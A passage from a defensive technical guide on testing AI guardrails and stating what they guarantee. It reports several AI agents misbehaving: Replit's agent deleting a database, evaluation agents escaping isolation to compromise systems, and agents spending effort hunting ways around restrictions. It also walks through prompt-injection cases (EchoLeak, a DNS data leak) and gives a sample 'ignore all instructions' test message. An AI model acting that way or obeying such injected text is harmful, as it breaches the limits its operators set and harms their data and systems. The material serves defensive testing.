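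Multiplying the three layers' miss rates would have overstated their protection, because the researchers could work on one layer at a time until they had an email that all three missed. The security policy governed only what the chat window loaded automatically, so an attacker willing to wait for the employee to click a link had only two layers to beat.

EchoLeak illustrates how someone could misread what combined protections guarantee, but it doesn't prove that anyone did. Reddy and Gujral don't record what Microsoft's engineers or customers expected the three protections to achieve together. The individual gaps could equally be ordinary faults in a filter and a list of trusted sites.

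Microsoft fixed the weakness on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on June 11, and customers did not need to do anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft also began removing some kinds of links and images from outside content, and reportedly gave customers a way to keep outside messages away from Copilot. There is no evidence that anyone used the attack on a real victim. In GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the vulnerability, the US cybersecurity agency CISA rates the technical impact as "total" and lists exploitation as "none".

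The fix didn't rule out other chains of bugs. In June 2026, The Next Web reported that the security company Varonis had combined three different bugs in Copilot's enterprise search. One click on a genuine Microsoft link could have given an attacker the user's emails, calendar entries and files.

### Instagram account recovery

In March 2026, Meta launched an AI support assistant that could take actions such as resetting passwords, and began offering it to some people locked out of Facebook or Instagram (Meta, 2026). On May 31, Meta discovered that outsiders were taking over Instagram accounts through High Touch Support, an AI-assisted recovery tool.

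The tool let locked-out users request a password reset link by email. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account and sent the link to whatever address the person gave. Meta's explanation involves no jailbreak or prompt injection.

The takeovers began on April 17, more than six weeks before Meta noticed. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people as affected. Meta considers this an upper limit because some of the logins may have come from the accounts' owners. According to SecurityWeek, the accounts included those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora.

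Meta wrote that the tool "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate part of the code. For account owners, this was an ordinary software fault, because anyone would expect a reset link to go only to the owner's address. The engineers who connected the tool to the recovery system may also have wrongly assumed that the address check covered every request, but Meta didn't say in the letter what they believed. Either way, a correctly working model gave no protection, because the check needed to be in the code that sent the link.

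Two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, kept the attackers out of accounts that used it, even after a password reset. Meta's March announcement also described an AI system that had stopped an account takeover in early tests by detecting a new location, a changed password and profile edits together. Meta didn't promise that this system would monitor accounts recovered through the support tool, though readers of the announcement might have expected it to.

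Meta switched off the tool the day the problem was discovered, cancelled the outstanding links and required a new security check for the affected accounts. It promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool, and started a review of account recovery across its other products.

### How typical the five cases are

Two studies from 2026 are broader in scope. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, compares eleven real attacks on agents with five established principles of computer security. The last column matches the five cases above to the same principles, though only approximately.

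| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that violated it | Similar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data doesn't reach untrusted places | 11 | AgentCore, EchoLeak |
| Least privilege | Each component has only the permissions its task needs | 6 | Replit |
| Complete mediation | Every request goes through the check | 3 | Copilot labels, Instagram recovery |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers can't alter the trusted parts of the system | 2 | None |
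| Allowance for human error | The design copes with people who misunderstand or misconfigure it | 2 | None |

The count for least privilege may be one too low. The text of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists least privilege among the principles violated in an attack that planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, but the paper's summary table doesn't.

One of the eleven closely resembles the AgentCore case. Claude Code required human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but it mistakenly exempted a common network command. An injected instruction could make Claude Code use that command to leak passwords through DNS lookups. In both products, data could still leave through DNS even though the control blocked more obvious connections.

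The table doesn't show how often each principle fails in practice, because the researchers chose the attacks to support their argument that developers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce security outside it. Several of the attacks are data leaks by definition, so it is less surprising that the information flow principle failed in all eleven. All eleven also involve an outside attacker, whereas Replit's agent deleted the database without one. The paper mentions another incident without an outside attacker, in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, running with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

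The second study, *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026), examined 295 security advisories, which are public notices of vulnerabilities in software packages. GitHub published these advisories between January 2025 and January 2026, and all of them mentioned language-model software. The study found no new kinds of coding error. The most common errors were familiar ones, such as letting untrusted text run as code or as a system command.

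Two people then independently labelled 100 of the advisories by hand, using a list of ten risks for language-model applications from the security organisation OWASP. They agreed well, and 37 advisories received more than one label. The most common label was supply chain risk (44%), which covers compromised models, data, tools and software components. It was followed by excessive agency (20%), meaning that a model has more autonomy or permissions than is safe, and prompt injection (18%).

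These results suggest that the Copilot and Instagram faults are not unusual, since AI products mostly break in the ways other software does. But the advisories concern open-source packages, and all five cases involve commercial services. The labels also don't record what users expected of a control, so the study can't show how often a misreading contributed. Advisories probably undercount misreadings, because they describe defects that a maker can repair. If a shop's developer forgets that a filter is in detect mode, for example, the filter has no defect and nobody publishes an advisory.

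### Why incidents can't give a failure rate

The five cases became public because Lemkin posted about Replit on social media, security researchers published the AgentCore and EchoLeak findings, Microsoft's customers complained, and Meta notified state authorities. The Replit deletion might never have reached the news if it had happened at a company with no audience. A count of acknowledged vulnerabilities could also miss the AgentCore case, because AWS decided the behaviour was intended.

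Successes are harder to find because an injection that a filter blocks may leave only a line in a log. Meta's total of 20,225 includes only people without two-factor authentication. Meta doesn't say how many accounts two-factor authentication saved after a password reset, although that number would show how much the extra layer helped.

Even a complete list of failures could mislead a developer choosing between controls. Suppose 10,000 products use one control and it fails in 0.1% of them, while 100 products use another and it fails in 5%. The list would show ten incidents for the first control and five for the second, although a product using the first is fifty times less likely to have an incident.

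## How to test what a control ensures

Developers can't learn from incident reports how well a particular product is protected, so they have to test it. They need separate tests for whether a control is active, which routes it covers, how often it errs, and what it adds to the rest of the stack. Testing in that order saves work, because measuring how many email attacks a filter misses is of little use if the filter never receives the emails.

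The tests should run on the configuration that customers use, or an exact copy, with test orders and a payment account that moves no real money.

### Is the control active?

Security scanners can check a guardrail's settings automatically. Prowler's *Configure Prompt Attack Filter with the highest strength for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a check on the filter's strength. Datadog's *Bedrock Agent Guardrails should have the Prompt Attack filter enabled* describes a stricter check for agents built on Bedrock, which also confirms that the filter is set to block attacks and to cover images as well as text. Such checks can find a filter left in detect mode, but they only read the settings. A company that uses InvokeModel and forgets the tags AWS requires could pass Prowler's check with a filter that has never inspected a message.

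Developers need to test a filter through the finished product, because a vendor's test page can mislead too. In *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, Klymok (2025) described attaching a filter to a model and trying every category of harmful content on an agent that used that model. The filter never triggered. A Microsoft moderator replied that the setup was probably fine, and that the filter worked in the "Try it out" pane but not when an agent called the same model.

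A good test message is an obvious attack with a harmless goal, such as an order to ignore all instructions and reply with a nonsense word. The shop's developer can use it in three steps:

1. Send the message straight to the input filter and confirm that the filter blocks it.
2. Send it through the product by every route: type it into the chat, email it to the shop, and put it in an order note that one of the assistant's tools returns.
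3. Look in the filter's log for a verdict on each copy.

The log is important because the main model may ignore the attack on its own, and the reply to the customer would look much the same as if the filter had worked. A different nonsense word for each route makes the log entries easy to match. The first test email should contain nothing else, since surrounding text can change a classifier's result. If the log has no entry for that email, the filter didn't receive it.

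Some vendors supply a test message. Anthropic, for example, has documented a string that makes its service return a refusal, so developers can check how their software handles one. The string doesn't test the developer's own filters. Frichette warns that an attacker who gets the string into a prompt can also force refusals, possibly until someone resets the conversation. A private test message avoids this problem.

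The best model for testing controls on actions comes from *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), which benchmarks how well coding agents work under security restrictions. To make sure that the restrictions were on, the benchmark's software ran three kinds of probe before each agent started. Direct probes attempted each forbidden operation and had to fail. Adversarial probes attempted the same operations indirectly, for example through a nested shell or a raw numerical address, and also had to fail. Enablement probes attempted permitted operations and had to succeed. If a required probe gave the wrong result, the software discarded the sandbox and started again with a new one.

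For the shop's $500 refund cap, the probes might look like this:

| Probe | Test | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Refund $500.01 | Rejected |
| Indirect | Refund $600 in another currency, or write the amount as "9,149.00" | Rejected |
| Indirect | Refund $300 twice on one order | Depends on what the shop wants the cap to do |
| Permitted | Refund $50 on a valid order | Paid |

Developers are most likely to leave out the test of a permitted refund. Without that test, they could miss a broken connection to the payment provider, because every forbidden refund would fail and the cap would appear to work. To test the double refund, the developer has to decide whether the cap applies to each refund or to the whole order.

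An error message doesn't prove that an action failed. In the AgentCore case, a connection appeared to fail although data had already left the sandbox. To deal with this, *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), a tool for measuring which of an agent's actions a control checks, uses two records. It first sends an action that the policy must deny, and begins the test only once the control has refused the action and logged the refusal. It then compares the control's log with a separate record from the operating system's kernel, the core program through which other programs reach files and the network. If the log reports a denial, the kernel's record must show that the action didn't happen. The shop's equivalent of the kernel's record is the payment provider's list of refunds.

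### Which routes does it cover?

The developer can now build a separate table for each harm, with a row for each route and a column for each layer. A cell gets a "yes" only if the layer inspects that route and could stop that harm. The table below covers unjustified refunds.

| Route | Input filter | Output filter | Refund cap | Human approval | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a chat message | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
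| Instruction in a retrieved email | No | No | No | No | **Empty** |
| Instruction in an order note | No | No | No | No | **Empty** |
| Refund of $100 or less | No | No | No | No | **Empty** |
| Refund above $100, up to $500 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Refund above $500 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Many small refunds | No | No | No | No | **Empty** |

The first three rows are ways for an attack to get in, and the rest are ways for it to cause a loss. An attack needs one of each, and the $95 refund from the hidden email uses two empty rows. Adding a control that covers either row would give the shop some protection. The system-prompt rule has no column because it applies to everything in the prompt but enforces nothing. Including it would put a "yes" in most rows and hide the gaps.

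The entries should come from the tests and the live settings, because settings can override one another. On Microsoft's platform, for example, if a developer assigns one guardrail to a model and another to an agent that uses the model, the agent's guardrail completely replaces the model's. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail scans for violence only in the user's message and the final answer, so nothing scans the tool calls or tool responses. Some preview controls, such as Spotlighting, take effect for models but not for agents, even when both use the same guardrail.

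The hardest part is listing the routes, because a developer can't mark a row empty without having thought of it. Comparing records helps here too. If the payment provider lists a refund that doesn't appear in the cap's log, the refund took a route that bypasses the cap.

Toyoda and colleagues showed that a plausible stack of controls can leave many actions unchecked. They had an agent carry out the same 15 actions under several arrangements of controls. With both the agent's own permission checks and a gateway in front of its tools, 8 of the 15 took effect without any policy check, including writing files and connecting directly to the network. A separate run with a control in the kernel also left 8 unchecked, including all seven tool calls that the first arrangement had checked. The two arrangements together should therefore miss only one of the 15. The researchers stress that "checked"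 means only that the action passed through the control, which may still have made the wrong decision, and the same is true of a "yes" in the shop's table.

### How often does it err?

Fixed and model-judged controls need different tests. For a fixed control such as the refund cap, a few cases chosen around its limit and number format are more likely to reveal a mistake than 300 random refunds. Estimating the error rate of a model-judged control, such as a classifier, takes many cases.

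Suppose the developer sends the input filter 300 attacks and it blocks them all. Its miss rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

If the filter's true miss rate were higher than that, it would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect result. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. Smaller tests give much weaker bounds, and a single miss raises the bound by more than half:

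| Independent attacks tested | 95% upper bound with no misses | With one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Independence is easy to lose. A developer might write 10 attacks and have a model reword each one 30 times. If the results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the survey-sampling formula that Kohli used for judges gives

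$$\frac{300}{1 + 29 \times 0.5} \approx 19$$

effective trials, so the bound is closer to 14% than to 1%. The bound also applies only to attacks like those tested. Three hundred attacks in English, all typed into the chat, give no bound for attacks in Telugu or in emails.

The test needs harmless messages too, because a filter that blocks everything never misses an attack. AWS advises developers to test with inputs ranging from potentially harmful to valid. The most informative harmless messages look a little like attacks, such as a customer writing "ignore my last message, I found the order number" or demanding a refund in capital letters. The bounds in the table also apply to false alarms. If the filter lets through all 300 harmless messages in a test, it might still block 1% of harmless messages in use, which for this shop means 10 customers a day.

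Human approval also has an error rate. To measure it, the developer can add unjustified test refunds to the approval queue and count how many the staff accept, preferably after telling them that such tests take place.

#### Why a fixed test set says little about an attacker

The bound describes attacks drawn at random from some collection, but an attacker keeps trying until one works. If the filter misses 1% of possible rewordings, it has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-case test without a miss, so an attacker who tries 300 independent rewordings has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer. In the experiments on whole stacks, the success rate against the same guard model depended heavily on the kind of attacker.

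Some weaknesses won't show up in a fixed test set, however large it is. For example, a test set written without knowledge of a fixed Bedrock tag would contain no inputs that try to close the tag early.

The developer should therefore also ask someone who knows how the stack works, and can see which attempts fail, to attack it. The result describes what a given amount of effort achieved, such as "two people found no way to get an unjustified refund in three days". The developer can't convert this into a miss rate and shouldn't average it with the results from the fixed set.

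#### Mistakes in the test itself

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that automatically rewrote a model's instructions and kept whichever version scored best. The model rated software from 1 to 5. One rewrite replaced all the scoring criteria with a placeholder, so the model's answers no longer contained ratings. The test code filled in a 3 whenever a rating was missing. Since 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose the broken instructions.

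A guardrail test can fail in the same way. If the script counts every missing reply as a block, a crashed filter gets a perfect score. The script should record "blocked", "passed" and "error" separately. Wahi also plants cases that no system can pass honestly, so a perfect score reveals a fault or cheating. The shop's developer could label a few ordinary delivery questions as attacks. If the script reports that the filter caught all of them, either the filter is blocking everything or the script isn't recording the filter's real verdicts.

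A faulty test can also exaggerate how much a control hinders agents. In one of Davidovich and colleagues' tasks, every agent failed under the strictest restrictions because the scoring program looked for a tool in a folder that the agents couldn't write to. When the researchers changed the program to accept the tool in other locations, the success rate rose from zero to 81%.

### What does it add?

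To find out what a layer adds, the developer runs the same cases through the stack with and without it. Suppose the shop is considering a second input filter and gets these results:

| | Without the second filter | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks let through, out of 300 | 30 | 18 |
| Harmless messages blocked, out of 1,000 | 20 | 45 |

The new filter stops 12 of the 30 attacks that used to get through. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 23% to 59%. At the shop's usual traffic of 20 attacks and 1,000 harmless messages a day, the filter would stop 0.8 more attacks and block 25 more honest customers, or about 31 customers blocked for each additional attack stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an attack costs the shop, and can't be judged from the filter's own miss rate.

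Totals can hide cases that got worse, so the developer should compare the results case by case. They should also run the cases with every layer off, since the main model may refuse many of the attacks on its own.

If a layer only blocks or passes text, one run can replace two. The developer puts every layer in detect mode, records all the verdicts and works out what each combination of layers would have done. In blocking mode, a later layer never receives what an earlier one has stopped, so its log doesn't cover those cases. This shortcut doesn't work for layers that change what the model writes, such as added instructions. The developer still needs to test the assembled stack in blocking mode, because layers can interact, as the extra refusals on Vicuna showed.

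The downside of restricting an agent's actions is unfinished work rather than blocked messages. Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 combinations of a model and its surrounding software on 89 tasks. Under the strictest restrictions, success rates fell by between 7 and 18 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%. Agents rarely gave up early. They spent longer looking for a way around the obstacle, then ran out of time or produced a wrong solution.

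The researchers predicted much of this by replaying the benchmark's worked solution for each task under the restrictions, before looking at any agent's results. For 50 tasks the solution still worked, and the agents' success rate on these hardly changed (74% before the restrictions, 72% after). For another 32 the researchers had to write a new solution, and success fell from 70% to 55%. The last seven tasks had become impossible. A developer who has recordings of an agent's successful runs can replay them under a new rule to see which ones break, without paying for the model.

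### Timeouts and outages

A filter that works in every test may still let everything through when it is overloaded. If the shop runs the filter as a separate service, the developer can point the assistant at a substitute that never answers, then one that returns an error, then one that answers just after the time limit. Sending the test message each time shows whether the assistant fails open or closed. The developer should also check that someone receives an alert.

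A developer can't switch off a filter built into a cloud service, but can simulate its failure. When Azure's filter doesn't run, Microsoft returns the model's answer with an error inside a field called content_filter_results. The developer can save such a response, feed it to the shop's software and see whether the software withholds the answer or shows it to the customer.

Requests for human approval can also time out. A developer can test for this by leaving a $200 refund unapproved in the queue over a weekend and checking whether the software pays it.

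### Retesting after a change

Test results apply only to the configuration that produced them. A new model, filter version, prompt template, gateway or tool can change what the stack ensures. If the shop starts letting the assistant issue store credit, for instance, the route table gains a row that the refund cap doesn't cover.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how a model update can change the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold. They set the thresholds of probes, which read the main model's internal activity, to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with another public version and left the probes and thresholds alone. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, which at the shop would mean about 150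 blocked customers a day instead of 10.

A common quality check, which measures how well a classifier ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, would not have caught this. The check's score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, never moved by more than 0.006 in these comparisons. If an update raises every prompt's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same while many harmless prompts cross the threshold. A developer therefore has to measure errors at the threshold in use.

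To keep the false alarm rate at its target, a developer can rescore the same set of harmless prompts after each update and move the threshold until it flags 1% of them. In Shire and Kim's tests, this restored the target rate without any newly labelled data. It doesn't measure the new miss rate, which requires a set of known attacks.

The stored prompts also need protection. With 1,000 of them, the new threshold is near the tenth-highest score. If an attacker replaces ten with harmful prompts that score very high, the threshold rises to their level, and the reset probe flags at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Shire and Kim's figures apply to probes that read the main model. A separate classifier that reads only the customer's message wouldn't shift when the main model changes, but it could shift when its vendor updates it.

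### Estimating correctness in use

Real traffic differs from any test set, but privacy rules may stop staff from reading it. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tests a second model that receives each input and the guardrail's verdict, then estimates whether the verdict is correct. The study ran three openly available guardrail models on 13 public datasets. On average, the guardrails missed between 46% and 59% of the inputs they should have flagged and raised false alarms on 6% to 10% of the rest. To imitate unfamiliar traffic, each test used a dataset that had supplied none of the second model's examples.

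The best version for each guardrail was a general-purpose model given ten examples. It correctly judged 79% to 84% of the verdicts, compared with only 58% to 69% if the guardrail were assumed to be always right. The benefit was larger for the weakest guardrail, and on some datasets there was no benefit.

Other versions returned a probability that each verdict was correct, which was useful for ranking the verdicts. With the best versions, an operator who allowed 15% of accepted verdicts to be wrong could accept the highest-ranked 38% to 52% of all verdicts and send the rest to a stronger model. But the probabilities were poor estimates of overall accuracy. Even in the best case, they differed from the actual share of correct verdicts by about 20 percentage points on average. The shop could use this method to choose which verdicts to check again, but not to report its filter's miss rate.

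Some organisations don't let even a model read the original text. For them, Faulkner and colleagues tested a version that used only a scrambled numerical fingerprint of each input, and it was much weaker. When at most 10% of the verdicts it accepted were allowed to be wrong, it could accept 14% of all verdicts for one guardrail and under 2% for the other two.

### What a small team can do

Evaluation can be expensive. In one of Wahi's runs, testing a change on 100 cases used about 45 million tokens, while proposing and reviewing the change used about 15,000. Those cases were mostly legal documents, which are longer than customer messages. At 2,000 tokens per message, testing 1,300 cases would use 2.6 million tokens, or 5.2 million to test with and without a layer. For a small team, the time needed to write realistic attacks and label the results is probably a bigger obstacle than the token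 bill.

A minimum set of tests needs no special tools:

1. Send the harmless test message by every route and look for it in the filter's log.
2. For each fixed limit, try one forbidden action, a few indirect versions and one permitted action.
3. Fill in the route table for the most expensive harm.
4. Run 50 attacks and 50 ordinary customer messages through the whole stack, and read every error.
5. Make the filter time out once.

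The first, second and fifth tests can run automatically before every release. The others need repeating when the model, a filter, the prompt or the tools change. Scoring can be automatic too. DataRobot's test software counts an injection as successful if a fixed word appears in the agent's reply, so no person or model has to judge the answer. The shop can also count an injection as successful if a refund appears on the test order.

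The objection is right about statistics. If a filter catches all fifty attacks in a test, the upper bound on its miss rate is still almost 6%, and Wahi calls test sets of four to eight cases a "smoke alarm rather than a measurement". A small team can't show that its filter misses fewer than one attack in a thousand, but it can make its safety depend less on the miss rate. Suppose the shop limits refunds without human approval to a total of $1,000 a day. A few tests can check this limit, including one where two refunds arrive at the same moment, since the software might approve both before updating the total. If the limit works and applies to every such refund, the shop can't lose more than $1,000 a day to refunds that no human approved, whatever the filter's miss rate.

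## How to state and communicate a guarantee

A developer who has tested a control knows what it covers and how often it fails, but the colleague who takes over the product, the customer who buys it and the auditor who inspects it know only what the developer tells them. After two or three retellings, "The filter blocked 270 of 300 attacks typed into the chat" can turn into "protected against prompt injection". A standard template with a field for each limit makes this less likely, because anyone who drops a limit leaves a visible blank.

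### A form for one control

The six questions about a guarantee supply the first six entries. Three more give the evidence, its date and the changes that would make the statement void. Here is the form for three layers of the shop's assistant, with invented test results:

| Entry | System-prompt rule | Input filter | Refund cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Refunds above the order total | Jailbreaks and injections | Any single refund above $500 |
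| Routes | Everything in the prompt | Customers' chat messages; not emails, order notes or tool results | The assistant's refund tool; not store credit |
| On detection | The model may decline, but no program blocks the refund | Blocks the message | Rejects the refund |
| Verdict | Statistical | Statistical | Fixed |
| Needs | The rule in every prompt | Blocking mode, current threshold | Every refund passing through this code |
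| On error | No signal | Fails open and alerts the person on call | Fails closed |
| Evidence | Injected emails led to excessive refund requests in 9 of 100 runs, against 31 of 100 without the rule | Missed 30 of 300 known English attacks; blocked 20 of 1,000 harmless messages | Rejected $500.01 and every indirect attempt; paid $50; log matches the payment provider's list |
| Date | December 1, 2026 | December 1, 2026 | December 1, 2026 |
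| Void if | The model or prompt changes | The filter or threshold changes, or customers start writing in other languages | The refund code, currencies or payment provider change |

The routes entry names exclusions because a reader who sees only "customers' messages" may assume that emails are included. The evidence entry gives counts because "90% effective" doesn't show whether ten attacks were tested or ten thousand. From "30 of 300", an auditor can work out that the true miss rate on such attacks could be as high as about 13%.

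Vendors sometimes update a filter without the customer noticing, so the filter's stated guarantee also needs an expiry date, such as three months after the test.

Even a mathematically proven guarantee needs its conditions stated. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) describes a system in which a solver checks each action an agent proposes against fixed safety rules. The paper proves, one action at a time, that the rules hold in every state the agent can reach. The starting state satisfies the rules, and the system halts any action that contradicts them, so each permitted action leads from one safe state to another.

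The theorem holds only if experts were right that the starting state is safe, the model has no access to the checker, and every action passes through the checker. Each action must also match its logical description exactly, with no side effects. A refund tool that also emails the customer a voucher would break that last condition if its description covers only the refund. A salesperson who repeats "provably secure" without stating these conditions promises much more than has been proved.

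### A statement for the whole stack

Copying the layers' statements into one document doesn't produce a statement for the stack, because the reader would still have to work out which routes are open. The developer should write one statement per harm, starting with the limits that hold even when the model does what an attacker wants. For unjustified refunds it might read:

> The assistant can't pay refunds above $500, and it needs an employee's approval for refunds above $100. It can pay any number of refunds of $100 or less without approval. An instruction hidden in a customer's email can trigger one of these smaller refunds; this worked in 9 of 100 attempts on December 1, 2026. Employees approved 3 of 20 unjustified test refunds. If the cap or the approval system fails, refunds stop, but if the input filter fails, messages go through unchecked. This statement is valid through March 1, 2027,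 or until the model, prompt, filter, tools or payment provider changes, whichever comes first.

A well-stated guarantee omits the number of layers and any single miss rate for the stack, because a single rate would average a route that a filter checks with a route that nothing checks.

Writing the statement can also improve the product, because it exposes gaps that a developer would be embarrassed to show an auditor, such as "Nothing limits how many." If the shop adds the $1,000 daily limit on refunds that no human approved, the developer can replace those words with a maximum daily loss.

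### Replacing "protected against prompt injection"

The vague claim leaves a reader to guess at almost every entry in the form. "Protected" could describe a filter that blocks messages, a filter in detect mode or a sentence in the system prompt. "Prompt injection" could refer to chat messages alone or to emails as well. A more precise version for the shop's business partners would be:

> A filter checks customers' chat messages for prompt injection and blocked 270 of 300 known English attacks in our December 2026 test. It doesn't check emails. If an injection succeeds, the assistant can issue refunds of up to $100 each without an employee's approval.

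Vendors describe these filters in terms that are just as hard to check. In its security guidance for agents, AWS calls Bedrock Guardrails potentially "a highly effective preventative control" against prompt injection, but later advises customers not to rely on prompts and guardrails alone. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) calls such filters "at best a safety net" for known attacks. Both descriptions could fit a filter that misses 10% of attacks, but a reader who remembers only "highly effective" would build quite a different product around it than one who remembers only "safety net".

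Stating a guarantee this precisely also shows attackers where the gaps are. If the shop publishes the fact that its filter skips emails, attackers will know to send emails. The shop can give the full form to colleagues and auditors, and publish only the limits that hold when an attack succeeds. The public version may leave out the gap, but it shouldn't imply that emails are filtered. Keeping the gap secret won't delay attackers much, because they can find it by sending one email.

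### Microsoft's promises of repair

A maker can also state a guarantee by announcing in advance which failures it will repair. Microsoft has done this since 2018 in its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, last revised in October 2024. If a reported weakness violates the goal of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance. Otherwise, by default, it will only consider a repair for a later version.

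A security boundary is a separation between code and data with different levels of trust, such as the one between two users' accounts. Security features build on boundaries to give robust protection against a particular threat. Defence-in-depth features also help, but they may have limitations by design, and Microsoft doesn't promise to repair a bypass. The names alone don't reveal which is which:

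| Windows feature | Stated goal | Category | Repair intended by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine boundary | One guest machine can't reach another's code or data | Boundary | Yes |
| Windows Defender Application Control | Only code that the device's policy permits can run | Security feature | Yes |
| AppLocker | Unauthorised applications can't run | Defence in depth | No |
| User Account Control | No unwanted system-wide changes without an administrator's consent | Defence in depth | No |

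Microsoft intends to fix a serious bypass of Application Control unless it uses an application the policy permits. It makes no such promise for AppLocker, even though the two have nearly the same goal and an administrator could easily treat them as interchangeable.

Microsoft also lists components that people commonly mistake for boundaries. Windows Server Containers, for example, are not meant to separate customers who might attack one another, and Microsoft recommends a different kind of container for that. Anything Microsoft hasn't named as a boundary doesn't count as one. That would be a sensible default for AI products too, where developers often have to infer from a name like "sandbox" how much separation they get.

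A defence-in-depth feature may be weak only because something it depends on is weak. Shielded Virtual Machines are supposed to protect a machine's secrets from a malicious administrator, but they rely on two other separations that Microsoft doesn't repair by default, so Microsoft doesn't promise to repair Shielded Virtual Machines either. Similarly, the shop's refund cap can't be stronger than the access rules that stop the assistant from changing the cap's code.

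The shop could sort its layers this way. The refund cap would be a boundary, so if someone gets a $600 refund past it, the shop switches refunds off until a developer fixes the cap. The input filter would be defence in depth, so a missed attack goes into the next test set. In the AgentCore case, AWS and outside researchers disagreed for months about whether data leaving through DNS was a defect. A published list of boundaries could have settled the question in advance.

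But Microsoft's reasoning about defence in depth applies only partly to AI guardrails. Microsoft argues that a bypass poses no direct risk by itself, because an attacker also needs a weakness in a boundary or some other technique. This holds only if there is a boundary behind the bypassed layer. The shop has nothing behind its system-prompt rule to stop a $95 refund triggered by an email. The criteria are also a statement of intent, since Microsoft limits repairs to what is "commercially reasonable" and reserves the right to make exceptions.

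### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Engineers use them, also called safety cases, for aircraft, railways and other systems whose failures can kill people. The statement form records what a control ensures, and an assurance case adds the reasons for believing it.

A good case also lists its defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine the claim if they were true. A small case for the refund cap might look like this:

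| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant can't pay more than $500 in one refund |
| Argument | Every refund passes through the cap, and the cap rejects any amount above $500 |
| Evidence | Every refund on the payment provider's November list appears in the cap's log; the cap rejected every forbidden test refund |
| Defeater 1 | The cap might compare amounts in other currencies without converting them. **Refuted:** it rejected 480 euros, which was worth more than $500 that day |
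| Defeater 2 | A maintenance script can pay refunds without passing through the cap, and the assistant can start it. **Sustained:** the shop removes the assistant's access and tests again |
| Defeater 3 | November's list may not include every rare kind of refund. **Accepted as a residual doubt:** the shop compares the lists monthly |

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until its authors have either dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. If a defeater turns out to be true, they have to change the argument or the system. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons behind each defeater, the assumptions behind those reasons, and how serious the problem would be. This record matters most for dismissed defeaters. If the shop dismissed the currency problem because it sold only in dollars, and later starts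 selling in euros, a reviewer can find the old assumption and reopen the question.

The main objection to assurance cases is confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and can nearly always find some. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts that the British lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the loss, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool". The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has criticised assurance cases in general on similar grounds.

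Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases and support their use, consider confirmation bias a credible criticism of them. They reject some other criticisms because they think these rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development.

Listing defeaters should reduce the bias, but *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic process, the search can itself suffer from confirmation bias and become superficial. A team also can never know that it has listed every defeater, so "complete" can only mean that it has dealt with those it found.

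Automating the review may not help much either. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) gives a language model written instructions for reviewing a case, including a search for defeaters. If the case has no issues, the model may skip that search and explain why the case is perfect. But a defeater search is meant to find doubts that nobody has looked for yet. The shop would do better to ask a colleague who didn't build the refund cap to write the list, and to reward that colleague for each defeater that turns out to be true.

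### What the tools themselves could tell developers

Many developers will never read a statement form, so the best place to correct a misreading is often the tool they are using. The tool can, for example, have safe defaults, warn about filters that inspect nothing, and label rules that no program enforces.

A safe default protects developers who don't know they have a choice, but it can mislead them if it has exceptions. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build agents, requires human approval for actions by default. But *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) reports that agents that start automatically, for instance when a record changes, can operate in the background without approval. A business owner who saw the default while setting up the agent could reasonably expect it to apply to automatic runs too. HubSpot could prevent this misunderstanding by requiring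 approval for those runs unless the owner separately turns it off.

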